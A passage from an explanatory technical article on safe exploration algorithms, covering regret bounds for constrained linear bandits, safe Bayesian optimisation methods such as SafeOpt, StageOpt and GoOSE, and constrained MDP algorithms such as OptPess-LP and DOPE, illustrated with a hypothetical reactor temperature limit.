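With $r_0=0.5$, the bonus factor is 11 at a safety gap of 0.1 and 51 at a gap of 0.02. The table below also shows how many rounds pass before the bound on average regret falls below 0.5, the most the learner could lose per round by always playing the safe action. The table uses two features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, $S=L=\lambda=1$ and $\delta=1\%$.

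| Present mean temperature | Safety gap | Bonus factor $\alpha_r$ | Rounds until the bound is below 0.5 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 0.10 | 11 | about 62,000 |
| 175 °C | 0.05 | 21 | about 240,000 |
| 178 °C | 0.02 | 51 | about 1.6 million |

No plant would wait that long, but it should not need to. In the earlier example, the learner got most of the way to the best setting in twelve readings. The bound covers the worst case and adds up several generous allowances, so it is more useful for showing how the difficulty grows as the gap narrows than for predicting how long learning will take.

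The factor may also be larger than necessary. The proof only needs the available improvement, $r(x^*)-r_0$, but uses $1-r_0$ because the learner doesn't know the best reward. For a sampling-based algorithm, Gangrade and Saligrama prove a bound that depends on the actual improvement but grows faster with the number of features.

This matters for plants that run close to a limit because they are already well tuned. In the reactor with one setting, each unit of $x$ raises profit by 0.2 and temperature by 5 °C. Starting from 170 °C, the available improvement is 0.4 and the gap is 0.1, a ratio of 4. Starting from 178 °C, they are 0.08 and 0.02, so the ratio is still 4. The hard case is a plant that runs hot and earns little while a much better operating point exists in another direction.

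If a plant has several limits, Pacchiano and colleagues put the smallest safety gap into the formula. A reactor with gaps of 0.1 in temperature and 0.02 in pressure would therefore need the factor of 51.

If the operators do not know $r_0$ and $c_0$, the learner has to measure them first by repeating the safe action. With noise of standard deviation 1, this takes at most

$$32\log(2T/\delta)\,\max\Bigl(\frac{1}{(\tau-c_0)^2},\frac{1}{(1-r_0)^2}\Bigr)$$

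rounds. Halving a narrow gap makes this period about four times as long, so an accurate operating history is worth a lot to a plant near its limit.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Any algorithm would incur some of this regret. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, if $T$ is large enough, for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of $d\sqrt T/(8e^2)$ and $(1-r_0)/\bigl(21(\tau-c_0)^2\bigr)$.

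The first term is the usual regret from learning in a linear bandit. The second comes from the constraint. With $r_0=0.5$, it is about 2.4 at a gap of 0.1 and 60 at a gap of 0.02. The second term doesn't grow with time, so the first eventually exceeds it. With two features and a gap of 0.02, that takes about three million rounds.

The proof of the second term uses two plants that differ in the cost of one option. This option is over the limit by twice the safety gap in the first plant and under it by one safety gap in the second, where it is the best choice. A good learner has to find out which plant it is in, but the costs differ by only three safety gaps and the readings are noisy. The number of tests needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap, and every test in the first plant loses reward.

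If the gap is only a few multiples of $1/\sqrt T$, the lower bound grows in proportion to $T$. So in the worst case, a plant that starts this close to its limit cannot learn to improve within $T$ rounds.

How close to the limit is too close depends on the noise. The proof uses noise with a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the whole range of mean costs. For smaller noise, the number of tests needed falls with the square of the standard deviation, so it depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. If readings have a standard deviation of 1 °C, a plant that averages 2 °C below its limit has a gap of two standard deviations, and a few readings are enough to distinguish the options in the proof. A plant that averages 0.05 °C below its limit would need hundreds of times as many.

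The two bounds still differ. The upper bound multiplies $\sqrt T$ by the inverse of the gap, while the lower bound has $\sqrt T$ and the inverse square of the gap as separate terms. They roughly agree when $T$ is about $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$, but not for longer runs. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound's inverse-square dependence on the gap is right.

Zuo and Stradi settle a closely related question, for limits on expected cost and rewards that may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They separate the starting policy's safety gap from the widest gap that any policy has, which they write as $\rho$. The best possible regret in their setting is of order

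$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{(\tau-c_0)\,\rho} ,$$

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. They prove both an upper and a lower bound of this form.

The first term arises because noise prevents the learner from telling, in $T$ rounds, whether the mean cost of a profitable action is exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt T$ above it. To be safe in both cases, the learner must sometimes choose a less profitable action with a lower cost. That action's cost is at most $\rho$ below the limit, so the learner must choose it with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt T)$. Over $T$ rounds, this adds up to a loss of order $\sqrt T/\rho$. The hard examples have one step and three actions, so the difficulty is already present in a bandit.

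The second term comes from starting near the limit. Here the learner has two promising actions and doesn't know which one has the wide gap. Until it finds out, it can choose them with a combined probability of only about $(\tau-c_0)/\rho$, and it learns little from each trial when $\rho$ is small.

To reach this bound, the learner searches for a policy with a wide gap. It compares an optimistic estimate of the widest gap any policy could have with a pessimistic estimate of the gap of the policy it is testing. During the search, it mixes the tested policy with the known safe one to keep the expected cost within the limit. It stops when either policy has a certified gap of at least half the optimistic estimate, and that policy becomes its new safe starting point.

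Suppose the starting gap is 0.02, the widest gap is 0.2 and there are 10,000 episodes. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt T/(\tau-c_0)$ is 5,000, while the new bound is $500+250=750$. In a plant, this would mean first finding a cooler way to run, even if it earns less, and then looking for more profit from there. Operators who already know such a setting could use it as the safe starting action and skip that first step.

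### Exploring at random first

Safe-LUCB, the 2019 algorithm of Amani and colleagues, relies instead on an initial $T'$ rounds of random safe actions. These actions cover every direction, including those that look unprofitable, so the learner gets a reasonable estimate of the whole safe region. The algorithm then applies the combined rule with an ordinary bonus.

The initial period has to be long if the best action is on the limit. After $T'$ random rounds, the uncertainty in every direction is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and so is the reward lost in each later round by staying back from the limit. The total loss is roughly

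$$T'+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}} ,$$

which is smallest when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. The regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ as well. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

The regret bound is much better if the cost of the best action is below the limit by a known amount $\Delta$. This could happen in a reactor whose pump reaches capacity before the temperature reaches its limit. The learner then needs to explore only until its uncertainty is smaller than $\Delta$, which takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log T/\Delta^2$. After that, the best action is in the certified set, the usual proof applies, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

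An operator will rarely know $\Delta$ in advance. Amani and colleagues therefore tried a version that estimates a lower bound on $\Delta$ as it explores and stops when it has explored enough. This version lowered regret in their simulations, but they did not prove a separate regret bound for it.

Comparing Safe-LUCB with LC-LUCB is not quite fair, because they solve different problems. Safe-LUCB's learner never observes the cost and has to infer it from the reward, using a known relationship between the two. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that their $\sqrt T$ bound carries over to that problem only in special cases. If a plant measures its cost, for example with a thermometer, the larger bonus seems the better choice, because the learner explores an unfamiliar direction only while it might still lead to a higher reward.

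### Choosing a direction optimistically

ROFUL, the algorithm from Hutchinson and colleagues, avoids the enlarged bonus by being optimistic about safety as well as reward when it picks the target that sets its direction. The candidates are all the actions whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit, and they include every safe action as long as the confidence set contains the true parameters. The best action is therefore a candidate, so the target's score is at least $r(x^*)$ with an ordinary bonus.

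Moving back from the target to the certified set loses the learner a bounded amount of reward. The target's lowest plausible cost is within the limit, so its pessimistic cost exceeds the limit by at most two half-widths. The fraction of the distance the learner keeps therefore has the same lower bound as the blending weight $\gamma$ above, with the half-width now measured at the target. As the learner collects data in the target's direction, it has to move back less.

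With the safe action at zero and $b$ for the safety gap, the regret is at most

$$\frac{2(\|\theta\|+S_a)}{b}\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\Bigl(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Bigr)} ,$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the true reward coefficient vector and $S_a$ is the assumed upper bound on the length of the cost vector. The term with $\|\theta\|$ is the reward lost by stopping short of the target. The term with $S_a$ arises because the learner overestimates the reward at the target but takes its reading closer to the safe action, where the same noise makes the reading less informative.

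The corresponding bound for the enlarged bonus has $2+2S_\theta/b$ in place of the fraction, where $S_\theta$ is the assumed upper bound on $\|\theta\|$. Which bound is better depends on the plant. Suppose $S_a=S_\theta=1$ and $\|\theta\|=0.5$. At $b=0.8$, the multiplier is 3.75 for directional optimism and 4.5 for the enlarged bonus. At $b=0.1$, the multipliers are 30 and 22, so the enlarged bonus has the better guarantee close to the limit.

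The simulations fit this picture fairly well. Hutchinson and colleagues simulated 30 random problems with $b$ between 0.25 and 1, and another 30 with $b$ between 0.05 and 0.25. In the first group, ROFUL had lower average regret than the enlarged bonus. In the second, the averages were similar, but regret varied less from problem to problem with the enlarged bonus.

Thinking in directions also gives a sharper bound when one direction is clearly the best. If every safe action in another direction earns at least a fixed amount less than $x^*$, the number of times ROFUL chooses a wrong direction grows only like $\log^2T$. Once the learner has identified the best direction, it only has to learn how far to go, which is a problem with one feature, so the part of the regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ no longer depends on $d$. The version of ROFUL with this guarantee must be given the difference in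 reward in advance. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the enlarged bonus can achieve a similar result.

### When cautious actions are just as informative

All these repairs address the same problem. The learner cannot take readings at the best action, and it learns less from readings closer to the safe one. This problem largely disappears in the model of *Safety by Design*, where the learner chooses a dose between 0 and 1 for each new case. The benefit, the harm and the noise in both grow with the dose according to a known function. Dividing a reading by this function's value at the chosen dose gives a measurement with the same noise at every dose above zero, so a cautious dose is as informative as a full one.

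The algorithm is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and it has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ without an enlarged bonus. A reactor would get the same benefit only if its readings became less noisy near the safe setting. If the noise comes from the thermometer, it is probably about the same at every setpoint.

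## How does it work when the shape of the response is unknown?

A plant's response to its settings is often curved. Yield may rise with temperature, peak, and then fall as side reactions take over. Gaussian-process regression lets the learner estimate such a curve without knowing its shape in advance. Its main assumption is that similar settings produce similar results.

The learner still uses optimism for reward and pessimism for constraints. Without a known shape, it can infer little about distant settings from a reading, so the certified set has to grow in short steps. Trying the most promising setting in the set may do nothing to enlarge it, so a learner that relies on optimism alone can stop making progress.

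### Bands around a curve

The user describes how similar two settings are with a function called a kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Bigr),$$

which equals 1 when the two settings are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. After readings $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, the estimate and its variance at any setting $x$ are

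$$\mu(x)=k_n(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(x),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of settings tried so far, $k_n(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each of them, and $\lambda$ allows for noise. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, and the nearest ones usually count most. The variance depends on where the learner took its readings but not on their values, so a surprising reading does not widen the band.

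The reactor still averages 170 °C at $x=0$ and has a limit of 180 °C, but now nobody knows how its temperature responds to $x$. Before any readings, the model predicts 170 °C at every setting, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The length scale is 2 units, the multiplier is 3, and we ignore noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Setting $x$ | Highest plausible temperature after a reading of 170 °C at 0 | After a second reading, 174 °C at 1.5 |
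|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177.1 °C | 174.1 °C |
| 1.5 | 179.8 °C | 174.0 °C |
| 2 | 181.9 °C | 177.1 °C |
| 4 | 184.9 °C | 185.7 °C |

The first reading certifies settings up to about 1.53. The second, taken close to that edge, extends the range to just under 2.5. At $x=4$, the second reading narrows the band only slightly and raises the estimate, so the highest plausible temperature goes up. With a linear model, the same reading would have narrowed the band at every setting.

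Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that a certain multiplier is large enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true curve $f$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\qquad \beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\bigl(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)}$$

for all settings and all rounds at once. As in the linear case, $R$ is a bound on the noise and $\delta$ is the failure probability.

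$B$ limits how rough the curve can be by bounding its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly the family of curves built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps. The norm is larger for curves that are taller or that change faster than is typical under the kernel. Suppose a curve is 3 units above zero at one setting and 3 units below it at another. Under the squared exponential kernel, its norm is at least 4.6 if the settings are two length scales apart, and at least 12.4 if they are half a length scale apart.

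The information gain, $\gamma_{t-1}$, is the most information about the curve that the learner could get from $t-1$ readings. With $\lambda=1$, ten readings at the same setting give 1.2 units of information, while ten readings at unrelated settings give 3.5. The gain therefore stays small when the kernel makes all settings in the range closely related. For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ adjustable settings, it grows at most like $(\ln t)^{d+1}$. For a linear kernel, the bound is $d\ln t$, which matches the growth in the linear formula.

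With $B=2$, $R=1$, $\gamma_{t-1}=5$ and $\delta=1\%$, the multiplier is 6.6. The SafeOpt paper uses a different formula, which Sui and colleagues took from earlier work on bandits without constraints. For comparable values, that formula gives about 700 in the tenth round, and a learner with such a wide band would hardly ever certify anything new as safe.

In experiments, researchers often choose a small multiplier for the width of the band. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, used 3 because exploration is faster than with the multiplier in their theorem. Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, used 2 to tune controllers for gas-turbine combustors. The theorems do not cover bands chosen this way.

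### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

Write $\underline c(x)$ and $\overline c(x)$ for the lowest and highest plausible cost at setting $x$, and $\underline r(x)$ and $\overline r(x)$ for the lowest and highest plausible reward. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new band that lies inside the old one, so its bands never widen. It also needs a bound $L$ on how steeply the cost can change. The original algorithm had a single curve for both reward and safety, but later versions keep them separate. In each round, the algorithm works out three sets:

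- The certified set $S_t$ contains every setting $x'$ for which some previously certified setting $x$ has $\overline c(x)+L\|x-x'\|\le\tau$.
- The possible maximisers are the certified settings whose highest plausible reward is at least as large as the best guaranteed reward, $\max_{x'\in S_t}\underline r(x')$.
- The possible expanders are the certified settings $x$ for which $\underline c(x)+L\|x-x'\|\le\tau$ for some $x'$ outside the certified set.

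Suppose the temperature changes by at most 4 °C per unit, the limit is 180 °C, and the highest plausible temperature at the edge of the certified set is 176 °C. The learner can certify one more unit, since $(180-176)/4=1$. If the lowest plausible temperature at the edge is 172 °C, readings there might eventually let the learner certify two units, so the edge is a possible expander. The algorithm uses this optimistic estimate of safety only to decide which certified setting to measure.

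The steepness bound is often hard to supply. Sui and colleagues point out that the algorithm can work without it by certifying each setting from its own band, as in the reactor table. Turchetta and colleagues did this in their experiments.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) instead certifies settings using only the readings, a bound on their error and a bound on the response's slope. With an error of at most 1 °C and a slope of at most 4 °C per unit, a reading of 174 °C would certify settings up to 1.25 units away. The safety guarantee depends on these two bounds. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the certified settings, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

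Once it has the three sets, SafeOpt measures the most uncertain setting among the possible maximisers and expanders. Suppose four settings are certified:

| Setting | Daily profit | Could it certify a new setting? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the present one | 50 to 52 | No |
| B | 55 to 60 | No |
| C | 47 to 56 | No |
| D | 30 to 44 | Yes |

B guarantees a profit of 55. A cannot reach that, so the algorithm ignores A. C might, so B and C are both possible maximisers, and D is a possible expander. If the algorithm compares the widths of the profit bands, as Dharmaputra and colleagues do, it measures D next, because D's band is the widest, at 14.

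### Why the highest optimistic reward can lead nowhere

Safe-UCB, the simpler algorithm that Sui and colleagues tested against SafeOpt, would choose B because its profit could be as high as 60. Suppose B's true profit is 57. After enough readings the learner can estimate this fairly precisely, but B's score never falls below 57 while the bands are valid. That is higher than C's score of 56 and D's of 44, so the learner chooses B forever and never tests the settings beyond D, even if one of them would earn 80.

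LC-LUCB's larger uncertainty bonus prevents this in linear problems, where moving part of the way to the best setting earns a proportional part of the improvement. When the response is curved, settings on the way to a higher peak can earn less than the present one. Each reading of D shrinks its bonus but leaves its shortfall at 13 or more, so no fixed bonus factor can make up for the shortfall in general.

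One alternative is to start with a period of random safe choices, as Safe-LUCB does. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) applies this idea to curves, but the user has to choose the length of the period in advance.

SafeOpt instead keeps choosing expanders as long as they are uncertain enough. This can lower a plant's performance during the search, because expanders are often at the edge of the certified set and may give little reward. Dharmaputra and colleagues were concerned that their combustor would pulsate strongly for a long time while the algorithm enlarged the certified set, so they tested a version that, after a set number of rounds, also limits the pulsation it is trying to minimise.

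### Expanding first, or only when it might pay

SafeOpt may switch between expanding and optimising from one round to the next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that separates the two. StageOpt first measures only possible expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time. Once their bands are all narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, it switches to measuring the point in the certified set with the highest optimistic reward. The dead end no longer matters then, because nothing is left to expand at that accuracy.

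Because its stages are separate, StageOpt also does not need a common scale to weigh expansion against profit. When SafeOpt tracks temperature and profit separately and uses both to measure uncertainty, it has to compare the width of, for example, a 2 °C band with that of a 500-euro band. StageOpt does, however, still need a common scale if there are several limits.

The researchers compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random curves with two adjustable settings and a grid of 25 by 25 points. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and StageOpt could use at most 80 of them to expand the certified set. It expanded the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and usually found a good setting sooner. With only one safety limit, the two performed similarly.

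StageOpt also chose patterns of spinal cord stimulation for one tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks. It chose no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. But it took 300 to 400 trials before the physicians judged that the safe region had stopped growing, so many of the trials went into expanding it. The method also assumes that the patient's response to each pattern stays the same, and any recovery over the ten weeks would make the later patterns look better than they were.

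Learning the whole safe region wastes readings if the best setting is well inside it. GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, expands the known safe region only where that might lead to a better setting. It maintains a pessimistic set of settings that are safe with high probability, and an optimistic set that also includes settings that might be safe.

An ordinary optimiser, with no safety mechanism of its own, proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If GoOSE has already certified the setting as safe, the learner tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures certified settings that could help certify the proposal or settings on the way to it. If this fails at the chosen accuracy, GoOSE removes the proposal and the optimiser proposes another. Hutchinson and colleagues' linear algorithm also starts from an optimistic target.

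In the example with four settings, GoOSE would measure D only if the optimiser proposed something beyond it. If the learner already knew that nothing beyond D could earn more than 50, the optimiser would choose B or C, and the certified set would stay the same.

Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with an ordinary optimistic algorithm and tested the combination on 40 random curves with one setting and ten with two. It approached the best reachable reward faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger with two settings, because the safe region then has a longer boundary, most of which is irrelevant to the optimum.

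In another simulation, a rover had to find a safe path across real Martian terrain. To find a first path, GoOSE needed 30% of the samples that a method without a goal used. These savings are not guaranteed, because the theorem's worst-case bound is the number of measurements it would take to explore the whole reachable region.

GoOSE can also certify a chain of settings in a single step, if the safety of each one implies the safety of the next. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same kind of repeated pessimistic and optimistic expansion to systems whose next state is partly random.

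The order of expansion and optimisation is still an active question. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes expanding first as the typical strategy for learning safe policies. Its algorithm, SOOPER, instead adds bonuses for exploration and expansion to the reward, so that it explores, expands and optimises with a single objective. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the usual way of calculating the bands but keeps SafeOpt's certified set, maximisers and expanders.

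### What stays out of reach

None of these algorithms promises to find the best safe setting. To see what they do promise, imagine a learner that can measure the cost of any certified setting to within $\varepsilon$. From a set $S$ of safe settings it can certify

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\bigl\{x:\ c(x')+\varepsilon+L\|x-x'\|\le\tau\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\bigr\}.$$

It can then measure the new settings, use the results to certify more as safe, and continue until the set stops growing. This final set is the reachable region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt measures only safe settings and, after a bounded number of rounds, can identify one whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in that region. StageOpt has a similar guarantee with a separate accuracy for each stage.

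This guarantee applies to the setting that the algorithm finally recommends. Unlike a regret bound, it does not limit how much reward the plant loses during the search. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of settings in the reachable region, and halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples it.

A better setting may be out of reach because unsafe settings surround it. Dharmaputra and colleagues give an example with one setting that ranges from 0 to 16. It is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, but not in between. If we turn their objective into a reward, the best setting in the first region is near 7.5 and earns about −101, while the best overall is near 14 and earns about 156. SafeOpt started in the first region, found the peak there, and never reached the second region.

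More readings near 9 would not have helped, because even precise knowledge of the cost there only lets the learner certify neighboring settings, which are unsafe. The car at the intersection in Roknilamouki and colleagues' example could switch from creeping to accelerating because a linear model predicts one from the other, but a kernel that fades with distance does not allow such a jump.

The learner cannot reach some safe settings even without a gap. Suppose every route to a better setting passes through a stretch where the mean temperature is 179.8 °C. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ °C, the learner cannot certify any settings beyond that stretch, because $179.8+0.5$ is above the limit. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would let it continue, but would require many more readings.

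The simplest remedy is a better starting set. Dharmaputra and colleagues note that SafeOpt could have found the peak at 14 if the starting set had included a few settings near it. Operators who have run a plant in two different ways should therefore give the learner settings from both.

*GoSafe* (2021) can find separate regions by itself if there is a safe backup policy. It tries an uncertified setting, monitors the system's state, and switches to the backup when that state reaches the edge of those known to be safe. Under the paper's assumptions, it finds a near-optimal setting even among separate regions, provided a suitable backup exists for them. In a plant, this would work only if conditions worsened slowly enough for the backup to prevent a safety violation.

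### Tuning many settings at once

SafeOpt calculates its sets on a finite grid. With 20 values for each adjustable setting, two settings give 400 combinations and eight give about 26 billion. A coarser grid is easier to compute, but its points may be too far apart for the learner to move safely from one to the next. In the reactor example, the first reading certifies settings up to 1.53, so a learner that could only try multiples of 2 would never leave its starting point.

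*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by searching in small cubes around the settings already tried, each with its own fine grid and its own estimate of the norm bound $B$. A local bound can be much smaller than a global one, because the response is often roughest in unsafe areas, such as where a controller becomes unstable. A smaller $B$ gives narrower bands and faster expansion.

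In one test, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt with a bound of 25 was too cautious to find the best setting in the available rounds, and with a bound of 1 it made unsafe choices. The new algorithm, which estimates the bound from data, stayed safe and found the optimum.

The researchers then tested the new algorithm on six simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a controller, changed the conditions (for example, by adding wind), and let the algorithm adjust between one and eight numbers to compensate. It improved the reward in all six tasks without violating a constraint. SafeOpt barely explored on the tasks with six and eight numbers, even with a small norm bound. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm improved two controller settings in 30 rounds, all of them safe.

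The formal guarantee is weaker than these encouraging results suggest. With the values used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of about 89%. It also assumes that the norm of the true curve comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves the algorithm generates, which the researchers acknowledge amounts to prior knowledge about the curve.

Methods for larger problems usually give a weaker safety guarantee for each trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) compresses many settings into a few numbers and searches a small region of the compressed space. It requires each trial to be safe with at least a chosen probability, so a threshold of 95% would allow an average of up to five unsafe trials in every 100.

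Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, present a method that alternates between quick local improvement and measurements in uncertain places. It consistently did better than existing methods on test problems with up to 100 settings. They prove that the error in the conditions for a constrained optimum shrinks at a rate that depends polynomially on the number of settings, whereas bounds for global searches typically grow exponentially. The theorem describes where the search ends up and does not guarantee that every trial along the way is safe.

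It is hard to say how much faster the newer methods are in general. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware and found that the field lacks standard test problems for control. In most comparisons, therefore, each research group chose its own tasks.

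## How does it extend to control over many steps?

Every choice in a bandit starts from the same conditions, but in a batch process, heating quickly at the start changes what the operator can safely do later. The learner therefore has to choose a policy for the whole episode, and to predict that policy's reward and cost, it needs to know how actions change the state. A CMDP describes these changes with transition probabilities, where $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ leads to state $s'$. The learner has to estimate these probabilities too, and an error in them distorts both the predicted reward and the predicted cost.

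A hypothetical batch has ten steps and starts in a normal state. After each normal step, the reactor has a 5% chance of turning hot, and it then stays hot until the end. Each normal step earns a reward of 1, and each hot step incurs a cost of 1. If the learner knows these rewards and costs exactly but estimates the chance of turning hot at 2%, it will predict an average of 0.9 hot steps and a reward of 9.1 per batch. The true averages are 2.0 and 8.0. If the limit is an average of one hot step per batch, the learner will certify a policy that produces about twice that many.

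A standard identity, the value difference lemma, gives the size of such errors. If $\hat P$ is the learner's model, then

$$\text{true cost}-\text{predicted cost}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\bigl(P_h-\hat P_h\bigr)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Bigr],$$

where $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the true expected cost from state $s'$ to the end of the episode. When each step costs at most 1, $V_{h+1}$ is at most $H$, the number of steps. The learner can therefore cover the error by adding an extra charge to the cost of each step, equal to $H$ times the total error in the transition probabilities there.

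This penalty is safe but crude. In the example, two probabilities are each wrong by 0.03, so the penalty is $10\times0.06=0.6$ for each normal step, or about 5.5 over the batch. That is five times the actual error of 1.1. Much of the later progress has come from reducing this penalty.

### OptPess-LP

The first algorithm to combine zero violation with a regret bound for CMDPs with unknown transitions was OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues. It needs a finite list of states and actions, so a continuous quantity such as temperature has to be divided into bands. Write $S$ for the number of states, $A$ for the number of actions and $K$ for the number of episodes. Rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

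1. **Count visits.** $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of earlier episodes in which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The averages over those visits give the estimated reward $\hat r_h(s,a)$ and cost $\hat c_h(s,a)$, and the fraction that led to each next state gives the estimated transition probabilities.
2. **Set a confidence radius.** This is $\sqrt{Z/N_h(s,a)}$, with $Z=\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. The same radius covers the reward, the cost and each transition probability.
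3. **Inflate the cost.** The pessimistic cost is $\hat c_h(s,a)$ plus $1+HS$ radii. One radius covers the error in the cost itself. The other $HS$ cover the transitions, because each of $S$ next states may have a probability that is wrong by one radius, and each may lead to up to $H$ of further cost.
4. **Raise the reward.** The optimistic reward is $\hat r_h(s,a)$ plus $\alpha_r$ radii, where
$$\alpha_r=(1+HS)\Bigl(1+\frac{4H}{\tau-c_0}\Bigr).$$
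As in the bandit, the extra bonus makes up for the best policy being outside the certified set.
5. **Test the starting policy.** If its pessimistic cost is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost and the limit, the learner runs it again.
6. **Otherwise, optimise.** The learner runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$.

Step 5 is needed because the starting policy fails the pessimistic test at first. The learner can still run it, because it was known to be safe before any estimates were made. Each run adds visits, which shrink the radii. Once the policy's pessimistic cost is below the halfway mark, policies close to it are also within the limit, and the learner can explore them.

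Step 6 uses a linear programme because the limit applies to the total cost, so the cost allowed in one course of events depends on the cost incurred in the others. Without a limit, the learner could work backwards from the last step and pick the best action for each state. The programme's variables are the probabilities that the policy reaches each state at each step and takes each action there. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these probabilities. Besides the cost limit, the programme has constraints that make the probability of being in each state match the probability of arriving there. The solution may be a random policy, for example one that heats quickly 30% of the time in a certain state.

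With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost of at most $\tau$, and its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$. The safety gap $\tau-c_0$ plays the same part as in the bandit bounds. The number of episodes spent on the starting policy is at most of order $H^4S^3A$ divided by the smaller of $\tau-c_0$ and $(\tau-c_0)^2$.

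### How much caution this means in practice

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, tested OptPess-LP on a simulated media buffer. A device stores up to 20 packets of video, so there are 21 states. At each of ten steps, the learner chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. Playback removes packets at random. The learner aims to avoid an empty buffer, under the constraint that it uses the fast service in at most five of the ten steps on average. The starting policy uses the fast service once on average.

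So $S=21$, $A=2$, $H=10$, $\tau=5$ and $c_0=1$. OptPess-LP then multiplies its radius by $1+10\times21=211$ for cost and by $211\times(1+40/4)=2{,}321$ for reward.

To bring the cost inflation at one state-action pair below 0.1, the learner needs

$$211\sqrt{Z/N}<0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N>2110^2\,Z .$$

With $\delta=5\%$ and a run of 150 million episodes, $Z$ is about 34, and the learner needs about 150 million visits to a given pair at a given step. It can make only one such visit per episode, so this takes at least 150 million episodes. Even then, the reward bonus at that pair is 1.1, more than the highest reward possible in one step.

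Leaving the starting policy takes fewer episodes. Its pessimistic cost has to fall below 3, which allows a total inflation of 2, or 0.2 per step. That still requires at least 36 million episodes, or about 4,000 years for a plant that finishes one batch every hour.

Nearly all of this caution comes from uncertainty about the transitions. If the learner knew them, the cost multiplier would be 1 instead of 211, and the number of visits would fall by a factor of more than 44,000. The method also adds the full radius for each of 21 possible next states, even though the number of packets can change by at most one per step.

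### DOPE: optimism about the model as well

Bura and colleagues reduced this caution in two ways. First, their algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), uses narrower intervals for the transition probabilities. If the learner has seen a transition in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ visits, the interval around $\hat p$ has half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,L}{n}}+\frac{14L}{3n},\qquad L=\log\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

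For a transition the learner has never seen, the first term is zero and the second soon becomes small. If $S$ probabilities add up to one, their square roots add up to at most $\sqrt S$, so the main part of the total charge grows with $\sqrt S$ instead of $S$.

Second, DOPE is optimistic about the model. OptPess-LP plans with its best estimate of the transitions, whereas DOPE chooses a policy and a model together, and the model can be any within the intervals. In the buffer, it could use the highest delivery rate for the fast service that is consistent with the data. DOPE selects the policy and model with the highest optimistic reward, provided that the pessimistic cost under that model is at most $\tau$. This is still a linear programme, but it needs a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step, which makes 8,820 variables for the buffer, compared with 420 for OptPess-LP.

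It may seem reckless to check a safety limit in a model chosen for being favourable. The safety proof works because the penalty covers whichever plausible model the learner picks:

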